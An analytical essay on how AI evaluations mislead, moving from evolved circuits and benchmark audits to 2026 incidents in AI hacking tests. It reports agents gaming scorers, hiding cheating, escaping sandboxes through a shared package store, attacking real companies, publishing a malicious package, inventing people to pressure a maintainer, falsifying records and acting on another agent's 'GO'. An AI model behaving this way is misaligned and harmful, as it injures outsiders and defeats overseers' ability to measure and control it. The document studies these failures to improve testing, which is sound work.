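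The original theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same outcomes. This assumption fails if customers learn how to get a better score or a rival bank changes its rates in reply. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) surveys extensions that cover several competing predictors, effects that build up over time, and people who influence one another. Each extension needs its own assumptions about how people react, and a company may have little evidence about those reactions before it releases the system.

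### Learners that change their own data

The bank lowered its error by accident when it predicted 0. A learning program may come to lower its error in such ways regularly. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies programs whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. A news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like. It can also improve its predictions by driving away readers with unusual tastes, or by making the remaining readers more alike.

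Causal diagrams can show that such an incentive exists. Krueger and colleagues add that a learner may behave as if it didn't, depending on how its developers train it. Their simplest example for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
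| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. A learner that cares only about the present reward should therefore defect, and Krueger and colleagues want it to, because such a learner has no reason to reshape its future data. The standard version of the learner defected.

They then trained many such learners side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners often began to cooperate, although each was still learning only from its present reward. Those that happened to cooperate left themselves in a better position, scored higher and got copied. If the engineers count only the individual learner as the agent, they will conclude that it ignores the future, and they will leave out the selection process, which favors learners whose actions lead to higher rewards later.

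Cooperation doesn't always require selection. Q-learning, a different learning method, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs without any copying. It tended to repeat its moves, so most of the cooperative moves it recorded came after earlier cooperative moves. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

In a news service simulated by Krueger and colleagues, training with selection made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. Often, the readers ended up being all of one type. The simulation shows that a change in training can strengthen a service's effect on its readers while the stated goal stays the same. It can't show how often real services change their readers, because it was built so that recommendations would do so.

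They also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its investment. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service. A company that relies on short-sighted training to prevent manipulation should therefore test the whole training procedure on the kind of system it plans to release.

### Fixed, drifting or joint

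An engineer who has to include other people or programs can treat them as fixed surroundings, as part of a drifting environment, or as agents in a joint model. The reviewer of the billing repairs shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the agent gets 10 of every 100 repairs wrong and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of these, so one faulty repair reaches customers. A new version gets only 6 wrong. Because the reviewer sees fewer mistakes, she relaxes and catches only half of them, so three faulty repairs reach customers and the service is worse even though the agent has improved.

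If the engineers treat the reviewer as fixed, they will predict 0.6 faulty repairs per 100 instead of 3. If they treat her as drifting and measure her again each month, they will get the right figure for the new version, but they will wrongly predict what would happen if they went back to the old one. She would soon notice the old version's extra mistakes and become careful again, so only 1 of its 10 mistakes would get through. A model in which her attention has simply declined with time predicts that 5 would. The engineers can predict her recovery only with a joint model, in which her attention depends on what the agent does.

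| Treatment of others | Main cost | Misleads an evaluation when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed surroundings | Little beyond one set of measurements | The others change, or differ from those in the test |
| Drifting environment | Repeated measurement and retraining | The agent causes the drift and somebody wants to change the agent |
| Joint model | Data on how each participant decides and learns | Its assumptions about the others are wrong |

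The joint model is also much larger. Ten agents with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰ combinations of actions, or nearly 10 million, at every step. But the joint model can describe a changing situation with fixed rules. Malenfant's game stays the same throughout, and only the single agent's view of it changes. If a peer's policy changes because it is learning, though, the joint model has to include the peer's learning rule, or it will go out of date as well.

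Modelling others as agents is most clearly worth the effort when the agent can influence how they learn. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents could steer one another's learning in simple repeated games, exploiting opponents in competitive games and leading partners towards mutual benefit in cooperative ones. An engineer who recorded these changes only as drift in the environment would miss that the agent had caused them.

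But an agent can be confident in a detailed joint model that is wrong. When GPT-5.2 faced a copy of itself, it behaved as if they shared a convention, and did worse than it would have by removing the wall. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for caution. Its agents faced opponents that were changing at the same time, and revised their strategies only when past results gave them enough reason to. They ended up closer to equilibrium than agents that revised more freely.

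To find out which treatment it needs, the company can keep one version of the coding agent frozen and run it on comparable repairs every month. If the results change, something around the agent has changed. To learn whether the reviewers are responding to the agent, the company can randomly assign them to the old or new version and add the same known faults to both sets of repairs before anything reaches customers. If both groups catch equally many faults, the company can reasonably treat the reviewers as exogenous for this purpose. If the group with the new version catches fewer, the company needs at least a simple joint model, with one line for how a reviewer's attention depends on the mistakes she sees.

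## How do omitted elements distort a test score?

The company that tests its reviewers already suspects that they matter, but a test score can also depend on something nobody thought of. The designers will then credit the result to the wrong cause. Two experiments with electronic circuits are unusually clear examples, because a circuit can't misread its instructions or try to deceive anyone.

### The cells that led nowhere

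*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment from the mid-1990s in which Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex let a computer design a circuit by trial and error. He used a chip with 4,096 small logic cells whose connections software can change, and confined the circuit to a corner of 10 by 10 cells. A string of 1,800 bits specified the design. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. Engineers would normally include a clock or a timing component. Thompson allowed neither, although each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones. Many people thought the task was impossible.

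The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five bursts of each tone, and scored the difference between the average output voltages. It then kept the best design and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering earlier designs, favouring those with high scores. The best circuit of the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly.

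Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every wire that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of the circuit. Next he clamped cells one after another, fixing a cell's output at 0 or 1 and undoing the change if performance fell. Only 32 cells affected performance, and a few of them had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of these still badly degraded performance, so the circuit depended on an interaction that the wiring diagram didn't show, even though it included every component. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

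The clamping test nearly missed several cells in one corner. Their individual effects were too small for the automatic measurements to detect, but clamping all of them caused a noticeable loss. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to find out which clamps were responsible.

Thompson also varied the temperature. During evolution, the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C. He heated it to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening. In each case, the output for one of the tones began to flicker.

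Thompson didn't try the circuit on another chip in this study, so we can't conclude that it could work only on the chip where it evolved. He moved it to a different region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another design from the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit depended on the particular piece of silicon it used, but evolution could quickly adapt it to a new one.

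### An oscillator that was a radio

In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, reported a dependence that extended beyond the circuit board. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25 kHz and without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. His board connected ten transistors through switches that a computer could set. At first he rewarded only oscillation and got nowhere, because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. He therefore decided to reward any strong output, even noise, to give evolution somewhere to start. If the frequency was above 60 Hz, the score was

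a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant, f is the average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. A steady 25 kHz wave gets the full second term, while one that varies between 20 and 25 kHz gets at most 80 per cent of it.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. They scored well because the test lasted only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals were stable enough over that time.

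A radio needs an aerial and a very high input resistance. Bird and Layzell identified the aerial as the printed metal tracks on the board that led to an open switch. The high resistance was evident when somebody put a hand near one of these circuits, because the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or made an electrical connection to earth.

Layzell's circuits also depended on other unexpected conditions. Some earlier ones worked only while his measuring oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave them a path to zero volts. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When Layzell reloaded one of these oscillators, it ran with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

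Simulating the circuits would have kept out the radio signals, but Layzell's successful oscillators did not oscillate when he simulated them, even with all the stray capacitance he expected the hardware to have. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could never have produced the radio, because its programmer has to specify beforehand everything that can influence the circuit. They consider the radio an achievement because evolution had built a sensor nobody designed. But the circuit would have been a poor oscillator, since it would have stopped working in a room without computers.

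### The scorer is in the environment too

Layzell's radios scored well partly because the scorer measured a frequency without checking where it came from. Sutton and Barto count the scorer as part of the environment, though designers tend to think of it as an outside observer. For a coding agent, the scorer is often a program on a machine that the agent can use, and it computes the score from files that the agent may have written.

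The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two ways this can spoil a test. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that nobody doing the real job would have, such as a published answer. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. An answer found online resembles the radio signals in Layzell's laboratory because it reaches the agent by a route the designers left out.

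In late 2025, CAISI searched its own records for cases in which a model had looked up the answer or passed a task without solving it. On 40 hacking puzzles, it found that GPT-5 had succeeded by looking up the answer three times and o3 once. On 498 software repairs, o3 twice copied from a later version of the code, and o4-mini passed five tasks (about 1 per cent) with changes that would not have fixed the fault. CAISI's search may have missed some cases. Unsuccessful attempts at such shortcuts were much more common.

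An evaluator can test for a suspected route by blocking it, much as Thompson clamped his cells. In an experiment cited by NIST, Scale AI blocked its models from Hugging Face, which hosts many test questions and answers, and scores fell by about 15 per cent. Some of this fall may come from losing legitimate material on the same site, so it doesn't measure copying exactly.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

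METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, could not settle on a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model exploited the tests so often. METR usually reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

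METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness, so it calculated the time horizon in three ways. The second column of the table shows the same three methods applied to 100 invented tasks. An agent solves 40 of them as intended, passes 20 by exploiting the scorer, and fails 40.

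| Exploited runs count as | 100 invented tasks | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40/100 = 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 40/80 = 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 60/100 = 60% | Over 270 hours | None given |

Unlike GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which came from different harnesses, Sol's three time horizons come from the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and the last is far longer than the time horizons it trusts its tasks to measure. Discarding the exploited runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Even the lowest figure depends on how well METR detected the exploits.

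The horizons differ much more than the percentages because small changes in success on long tasks can greatly change a time horizon. As a simplified example, suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, and its success rate falls by 10 points each time the task length doubles. The rate reaches 50 per cent at 8 hours. If exploits on the longer tasks reduce the fall to 5 points per doubling, the rate reaches 50 per cent at 64 hours, even if the test contains no task longer than a day.

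METR believed, based on other evidence, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This evidence was the benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

In the invented example, suppose the agent could have solved x of the 20 exploited tasks as intended. Its real ability is then (40 + x) per cent, between 40 and 60. Discarding the runs gives the right answer only if x is 10, meaning the agent would have done as well on these tasks as on the other 80. That's unlikely if it mostly used exploits when a task was too hard. Counting the runs as failures assumes that x is 0 and that the engineers found every exploit. If they catch only 15 of the 20, they will report 45 per cent instead of 40.

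How the engineers count exploits can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose a second agent solves 45 tasks as intended and never exploits the scorer. It ranks above the first agent only if the engineers count exploits as failures. If they discard the exploits instead, the first agent still scores 50 per cent. NIST warns that loopholes can penalize models that follow instructions more faithfully.

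### A fault in the agent, a fault in the test, or a skill

People who see an exploited run may blame the agent, blame the test, or be impressed. There is some evidence for each response.

METR regards cheating and concealing misbehaviour as undesirable tendencies in Sol. An employer who caught a contractor breaking explicit rules and hiding it would likewise worry about more than the quality of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably admit this when asked. The Decoder reports that in tests of hacking skill, with 475 runs per model, the cheating rates of five models ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

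But an agent can only break rules it has been given. CAISI found that its own instructions were inconsistent. It had not told models to avoid looking up answers to the hacking puzzles. In another test, it had forbidden them to look up more information about a software flaw, although it thought they could reasonably download and study the program's source code. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Each rate therefore describes a model in a particular test with particular instructions, and may change if any of these changes.

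Layzell's circuits had no rules to break when they picked up radio signals, yet their scores were as misleading as Sol's, so a test can be faulty whatever the agent's character. However, repairing the test may not be enough. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company, which develops coding models, removed a flaw that had let its agent find the reference solutions. It then discovered further exploits, some of which it thought test repairs alone could not prevent, and found similar behaviour in other companies' models. Poolside concluded that agents also need better instruction and training about what counts as cheating.

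Exploiting a test can also take skill. CAISI caught only o3 and GPT-5 solving puzzles with online answers, and both were among the newer and more capable models it examined. NIST also cites an experiment with coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, in which the more capable models generally cheated more. But the skill may not be the one the designers meant to measure. Layzell's circuit was a decent radio receiver, but its score didn't show that it could generate a wave.

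These responses are compatible because they address different questions about the same run. If the coding agent passes a billing test by weakening the test, the manager has no evidence that it can repair billing faults. She should count the run as a failure even if the engineers were careless with the file permissions. For this purpose, NIST considers whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. The security officer will be more interested in the run than the manager, because it shows that the agent can find and use a weakness. Whoever decides whether to let the agent work unsupervised needs to know whether it ignored clear instructions.

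The company could therefore report 40 per cent as the main score and state separately that the agent exploited the scorer in another 20 per cent of tasks. Repairing those 20 tasks and running them again would be better still, because the company would then measure x instead of assuming it.

### What audits have found

Flawed tests are common enough that several groups now audit them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. They examined ten popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and found that seven violated the first condition and seven the second. Some of the resulting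 errors were large:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Accepts doing nothing as success on deliberately impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Lets agents reach the files used for scoring | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Checks programs on too narrow a range of inputs | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Relies on live websites that later changed | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

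On the airline tasks, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38 per cent, beating an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35. The empty agent's score reflected neither dishonesty nor skill. OSWorld shows the opposite error. Its designers wrote scoring rules for websites as they looked at the time, and 13 of 46 browser tasks broke when the sites changed. An engineer comparing this year's score with last year's might have concluded that an agent had become worse.

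Newer audits have found similar problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers move to a newer set of coding tasks, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated review with a final human check had found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken (27.4 per cent), and experienced software engineers, five per task, had found 249 (34.1 per cent). Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected correct work. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete work. The results differed most for this second kind of flaw, which the engineers found in 9.4 per cent of tasks and the automated review in 4.1 per cent. Automated auditors may therefore be worse than engineers at noticing flaws that inflate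 a model's score.

OpenAI also reports that the best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. At 80.3 per cent, a model passes about 587 of the 731 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 that the automated review flagged as broken, or 105 by the engineers' count. It may have passed these by guessing the hidden requirements, remembering the original solution, or benefiting from a lax test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

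A flawed benchmark may still rank agents correctly. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by as much as 12 points, but the order hardly changed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means identical order. A buyer could have used the old scores to choose between these agents, but one who needed a success rate of at least 80 per cent might have rejected a suitable agent. The ranking is less likely to hold when only some agents exploit the flaws, as in the example with 40 and 45 solved tasks.

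Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, tested the worst case by building a program that searches a benchmark for ways to score highly without doing the work. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. This shows that the scores can be faked, but not how often ordinary agents fake them. CAISI's figure of 1 per cent is better evidence of that, but only for the older models CAISI examined. If evaluators close the flaws, they don't have to guess whether the next model will exploit them.

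### Repairing the test

Audits have measurably improved some benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. The scorer had accepted a trace of one kind of attack as proof that the attack had worked, which raised scores by 32.5 points. Agents could also reach a server by an unintended shortcut, and success rates fell by 10 per cent when the developers closed it. Wang and colleagues repeatedly found and repaired flaws in four benchmarks with sound basic designs. The share of tasks that their program could exploit fell from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent. After three rounds, it could exploit no tasks on two of the benchmarks, though another program might still find flaws.

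Several groups recommend keeping answers and scoring files out of the agent's reach and freezing the outside resources the test relies on, though this can make a test less realistic. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but in its hacking tests it lets agents install packages and visit an approved list of sites, because people who do this work use them too. CAISI also wants benchmark developers to publish what an agent may reach and which rules it must follow. It had been running one popular coding test with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their records.

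Run records can also show how an agent solved a task. Terminal-Bench plans to have an AI judge examine every passing run and to let submitters challenge the judge's findings. It treats an agent's use of a loophole separately from cheating by submitters, such as altering the benchmark to help their own agent. But examining only passing runs will miss tests that are too strict, because those tests fail correct solutions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro examined failures as well.

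The company can check its billing tests with little effort before it runs the coding agent. An agent that does nothing should score 0, and repairs that engineers have already verified should score 100. If doing nothing scores 5 and the verified repairs score 92, at least 13 of the 100 tasks need fixing, assuming that no task fails both checks. The engineers can then block the network, or any other route they suspect, and see whether the agent's score changes.

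These checks can't reveal an influence that stays the same in every run. For his next circuits, Thompson planned to score each design on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a design could not succeed by suiting only one chip or one set of conditions. The engineers could run the coding agent on several machines with different settings and package versions. They would still have to think about what the machines have in common, since ten of Layzell's boards in the same laboratory could all have picked up signals from the same computers.

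## What happens when a test's real environment is larger than its designers believed?

An evaluator who blocks the network to see whether a score changes relies on the block working. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each found that agents in their hacking tests had acted against real organizations. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a target machine and retrieves a piece of secret data, the flag, as proof. Because the agent is told to attack something, a mistake about what it can reach may harm people unconnected to the test.

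### Where each boundary failed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have gained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, had left the connection open. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four runs Claude attacked the real one. In another, it published a harmful package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. In the third, it lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company's systems.

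Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The 141,006 runs include every run with a possible way out, whether or not Claude found it or had any reason to look, so 1 in 23,500 isn't the rate at which Claude attacks outsiders when it can.

The first search also missed an incident from January, which Anthropic reported in September. This fourth incident brought the total to seven runs. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case at OpenAI, whose models broke into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Again, somebody had left the internet connected by mistake, and the website had the same name as the test's fictional company.

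AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it.

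AISI's engineers knew the internet was part of the environment, but they expected agents to use it for downloads and didn't foresee that agents would approach people. They made the same kind of mistake as the engineer who includes a package registry in her model but draws only the arrow for downloads. According to OpenAI, the prompt specified which networks the agents could attack and listed several systems that were off limits. It did not specify what they could do on the open internet.

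OpenAI's designers meant to seal their agents off from the internet and one another. In the ExploitGym test, each agent worked on its own isolated machine and could install software from an internal package store. But all the agents shared the store, and it was connected to the internet. They used the store to leave each other messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, so the engineers' separate tests partly became one large test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

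There had been warnings. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message between agents to 12 May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a message board that agents had improvised in the package store, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after a compromise and an outage, and resumed its hacking tests two days later. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. The engineers had repaired the store, but the people in charge of the response hadn't understood that the agents were no longer separate.

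| Test | Intended environment | What the agents could reach | What they appeared to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's capture-the-flag tests | A sealed simulation | The open internet | Mostly that whatever they reached was part of the exercise |
| AISI's simulated networks | The networks, plus the internet for downloads | Anyone they could contact online | Unclear, as the evidence is mixed |
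| ExploitGym | Separate sealed machines and a package store | One another, the internet, and parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | That Hugging Face was real and outside the task |

### The same act under different beliefs

Anthropic's prompts passed the engineers' mistake on to the agent. Suppose the billing company tells its coding agent that every customer in the database is invented, and the agent charges 200 cards to test its fix. If the customers are real, they lose money, but a careful employee with the same information might have made the same charges. We would judge the agent differently if it had already seen live confirmations from the bank and carried on, even though the list of 200 charges would be identical.

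The Claude models interpreted the evidence differently. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped much later, after recognizing a real company.

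In July, Anthropic largely accepted these explanations. But an agent's stated belief may be a mistake or an excuse. A careful agent and an indifferent one will both attack a target they are sure is fictional, so investigators can't tell them apart by an attack in an ordinary closed test. They can instead change the evidence and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too, as in Kenton and colleagues' test with the heater and the cooler.

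For its September report, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records after editing what they had seen. The results for Mythos 5 were:

| Change to the record | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Stronger evidence that the internet was real | Said that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
| A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | Never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
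| A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before it acted | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |

Mythos 5 heeded the flat statement, which an agent that cared nothing about outsiders would have ignored. But it did not slow down once it thought the target might be real, whereas a careful agent that was merely mistaken would have. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment after only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could interpret the evidence correctly, but not while it was absorbed in the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and calls the model's willingness to continue despite possible harm recklessness.

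The model that stopped also looks less reassuring after these experiments. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from it. But when researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognized the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. What this implies depends on how its decisions are related. If every further stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that it would still be attacking after twelve stretches is

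0.945¹² ≈ 0.51,

so about half of such runs would end within 120 actions. If it tends to make the same decision each time, most runs might never end that way. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The instructions also affected the model's behavior. When researchers told the same model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In the original test, it didn't have that option and looked for another target.

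These experiments have limits. The edited records still contained the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and other AI models graded most of the results. Attempts to read Mythos 5's beliefs from its internal activity gave only weak evidence that it had doubts it didn't write down.

### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

In the OpenAI incident, the agents' notes show more awareness. One agent wrote that using someone else's leaked credentials against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Another hesitated until a third agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes all of these and concludes that the agents didn't reliably distrust goals from other agents.

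The models' motive is harder to establish. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that they were after answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. METR later concluded that they knew the attack was out of scope and seemed to want information about how the scorer worked more than answer keys. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These models had already worked out the flags by improper means, but they believed that the scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained them.

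OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags at the start, so the attack did not raise their scores. They could reach more than the designers believed, and they were wrong about what was scoring them.

OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts overlap, since agents did search for solutions and OpenAI also describes their efforts to satisfy the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because moving the answers somewhere safe would discourage an agent looking for answers, but one trying to understand its scorer may still seek out any system that holds records of earlier tests.

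METR's finding is about an apparent motive and rests on a short investigation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long records, and could not question the main model involved. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records. Still, METR's account is better supported than the early reports because METR had the agents' private reasoning as well as their messages.

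### Outsiders as unwilling subjects

Nobody at the companies that Claude attacked had agreed to take part in a test. In the most serious case, Claude gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Hugging Face did notice the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. During those four days, Hugging Face had no way to know that the attack came from somebody's test.

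Evaluators therefore face a practical question about who speaks for people outside a project. After a run, they can compensate an affected company or help it repair the damage, but it is too late to ask for its consent.

People outside the test also affect its result. AISI found no evidence of real harm from its incident, partly because the maintainer refused the malicious code and a member of the public opened a suspicious file only in a protected environment. AISI acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. The lack of harm is as much evidence of these people's vigilance as it is evidence about the agent, since the same run could have caused serious harm if the maintainer had been less suspicious.

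An open environment can also connect runs that evaluators mean to keep separate. One agent in AISI's test left behind public messages and working accounts, which later agents found and used. The 9 runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 are therefore not independent. Some may have happened only because an earlier one did, and the rate could be quite different if AISI erased all traces between runs. OpenAI's message board had the same effect on a much larger scale.

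### From a closed test to open use

A closed test avoids these problems if it really is closed. It is also easier to repeat, because its environment stays the same. But a skilled attacker would normally have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what an agent can do. Evaluators have to decide how much realism is worth the risk to outsiders.

Closed tests are also poor at measuring how an agent will treat outsiders. If there is nobody outside the exercise to attack, every agent will record zero attacks on outsiders, whatever it would do elsewhere. And if the agent believes that everything around it is fictional, an attack is weak evidence of how it would treat a target it thought was real.

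Suppose an agent attacks outsiders only when it has decided that its surroundings are simulated. Its rate of attack in the real world is then

(chance that it takes the real world for a simulation) × (chance that it attacks if it does).

Suppose an agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation has a 50 per cent chance of attacking. If it makes that mistake in 1 per cent of runs, it will attack in 0.5 per cent of all runs. If it makes the mistake in 75 per cent, it will attack in 37.5 per cent. A simulation can measure how likely the agent is to attack when it believes it is in a simulation, but the chance of the mistake depends on how the agent reads the real world. A rate of 75 per cent is plausible in a confusing case. When Anthropic replayed the period in which its research model was examining the internet, the model concluded three times out of four that it was in a simulation.

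This makes the newer models hard to judge. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They may be much safer in the real world than in the simulation, or they may be quick to call things simulations.

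The software around the model also changes between testing and use. Developers usually switch off some safeguards in hacking tests to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. A rate of 20 per cent for the bare model, for example, would fall to less than 0.2 per cent. The lower rate is the relevant one for ChatGPT customers, but a security officer at a laboratory where researchers run the bare model needs to know the higher one.

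AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access in each test, control more finely which connections an agent can make, and use monitoring that can block an action during a run. Its tests would then be partly open, like those CAISI runs with lists of approved sites. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these security changes and the remaining work.

### Forbidden targets inside a simulation

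Evaluators can also simulate everything the agent might reach, including the companies, software projects and people it has no permission to attack. These are all fictional, as is its assigned target, so if the agent oversteps, the evaluators can learn from it without anyone being harmed.

AISI used this approach in September and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach victims through software they trust. TNW reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off.

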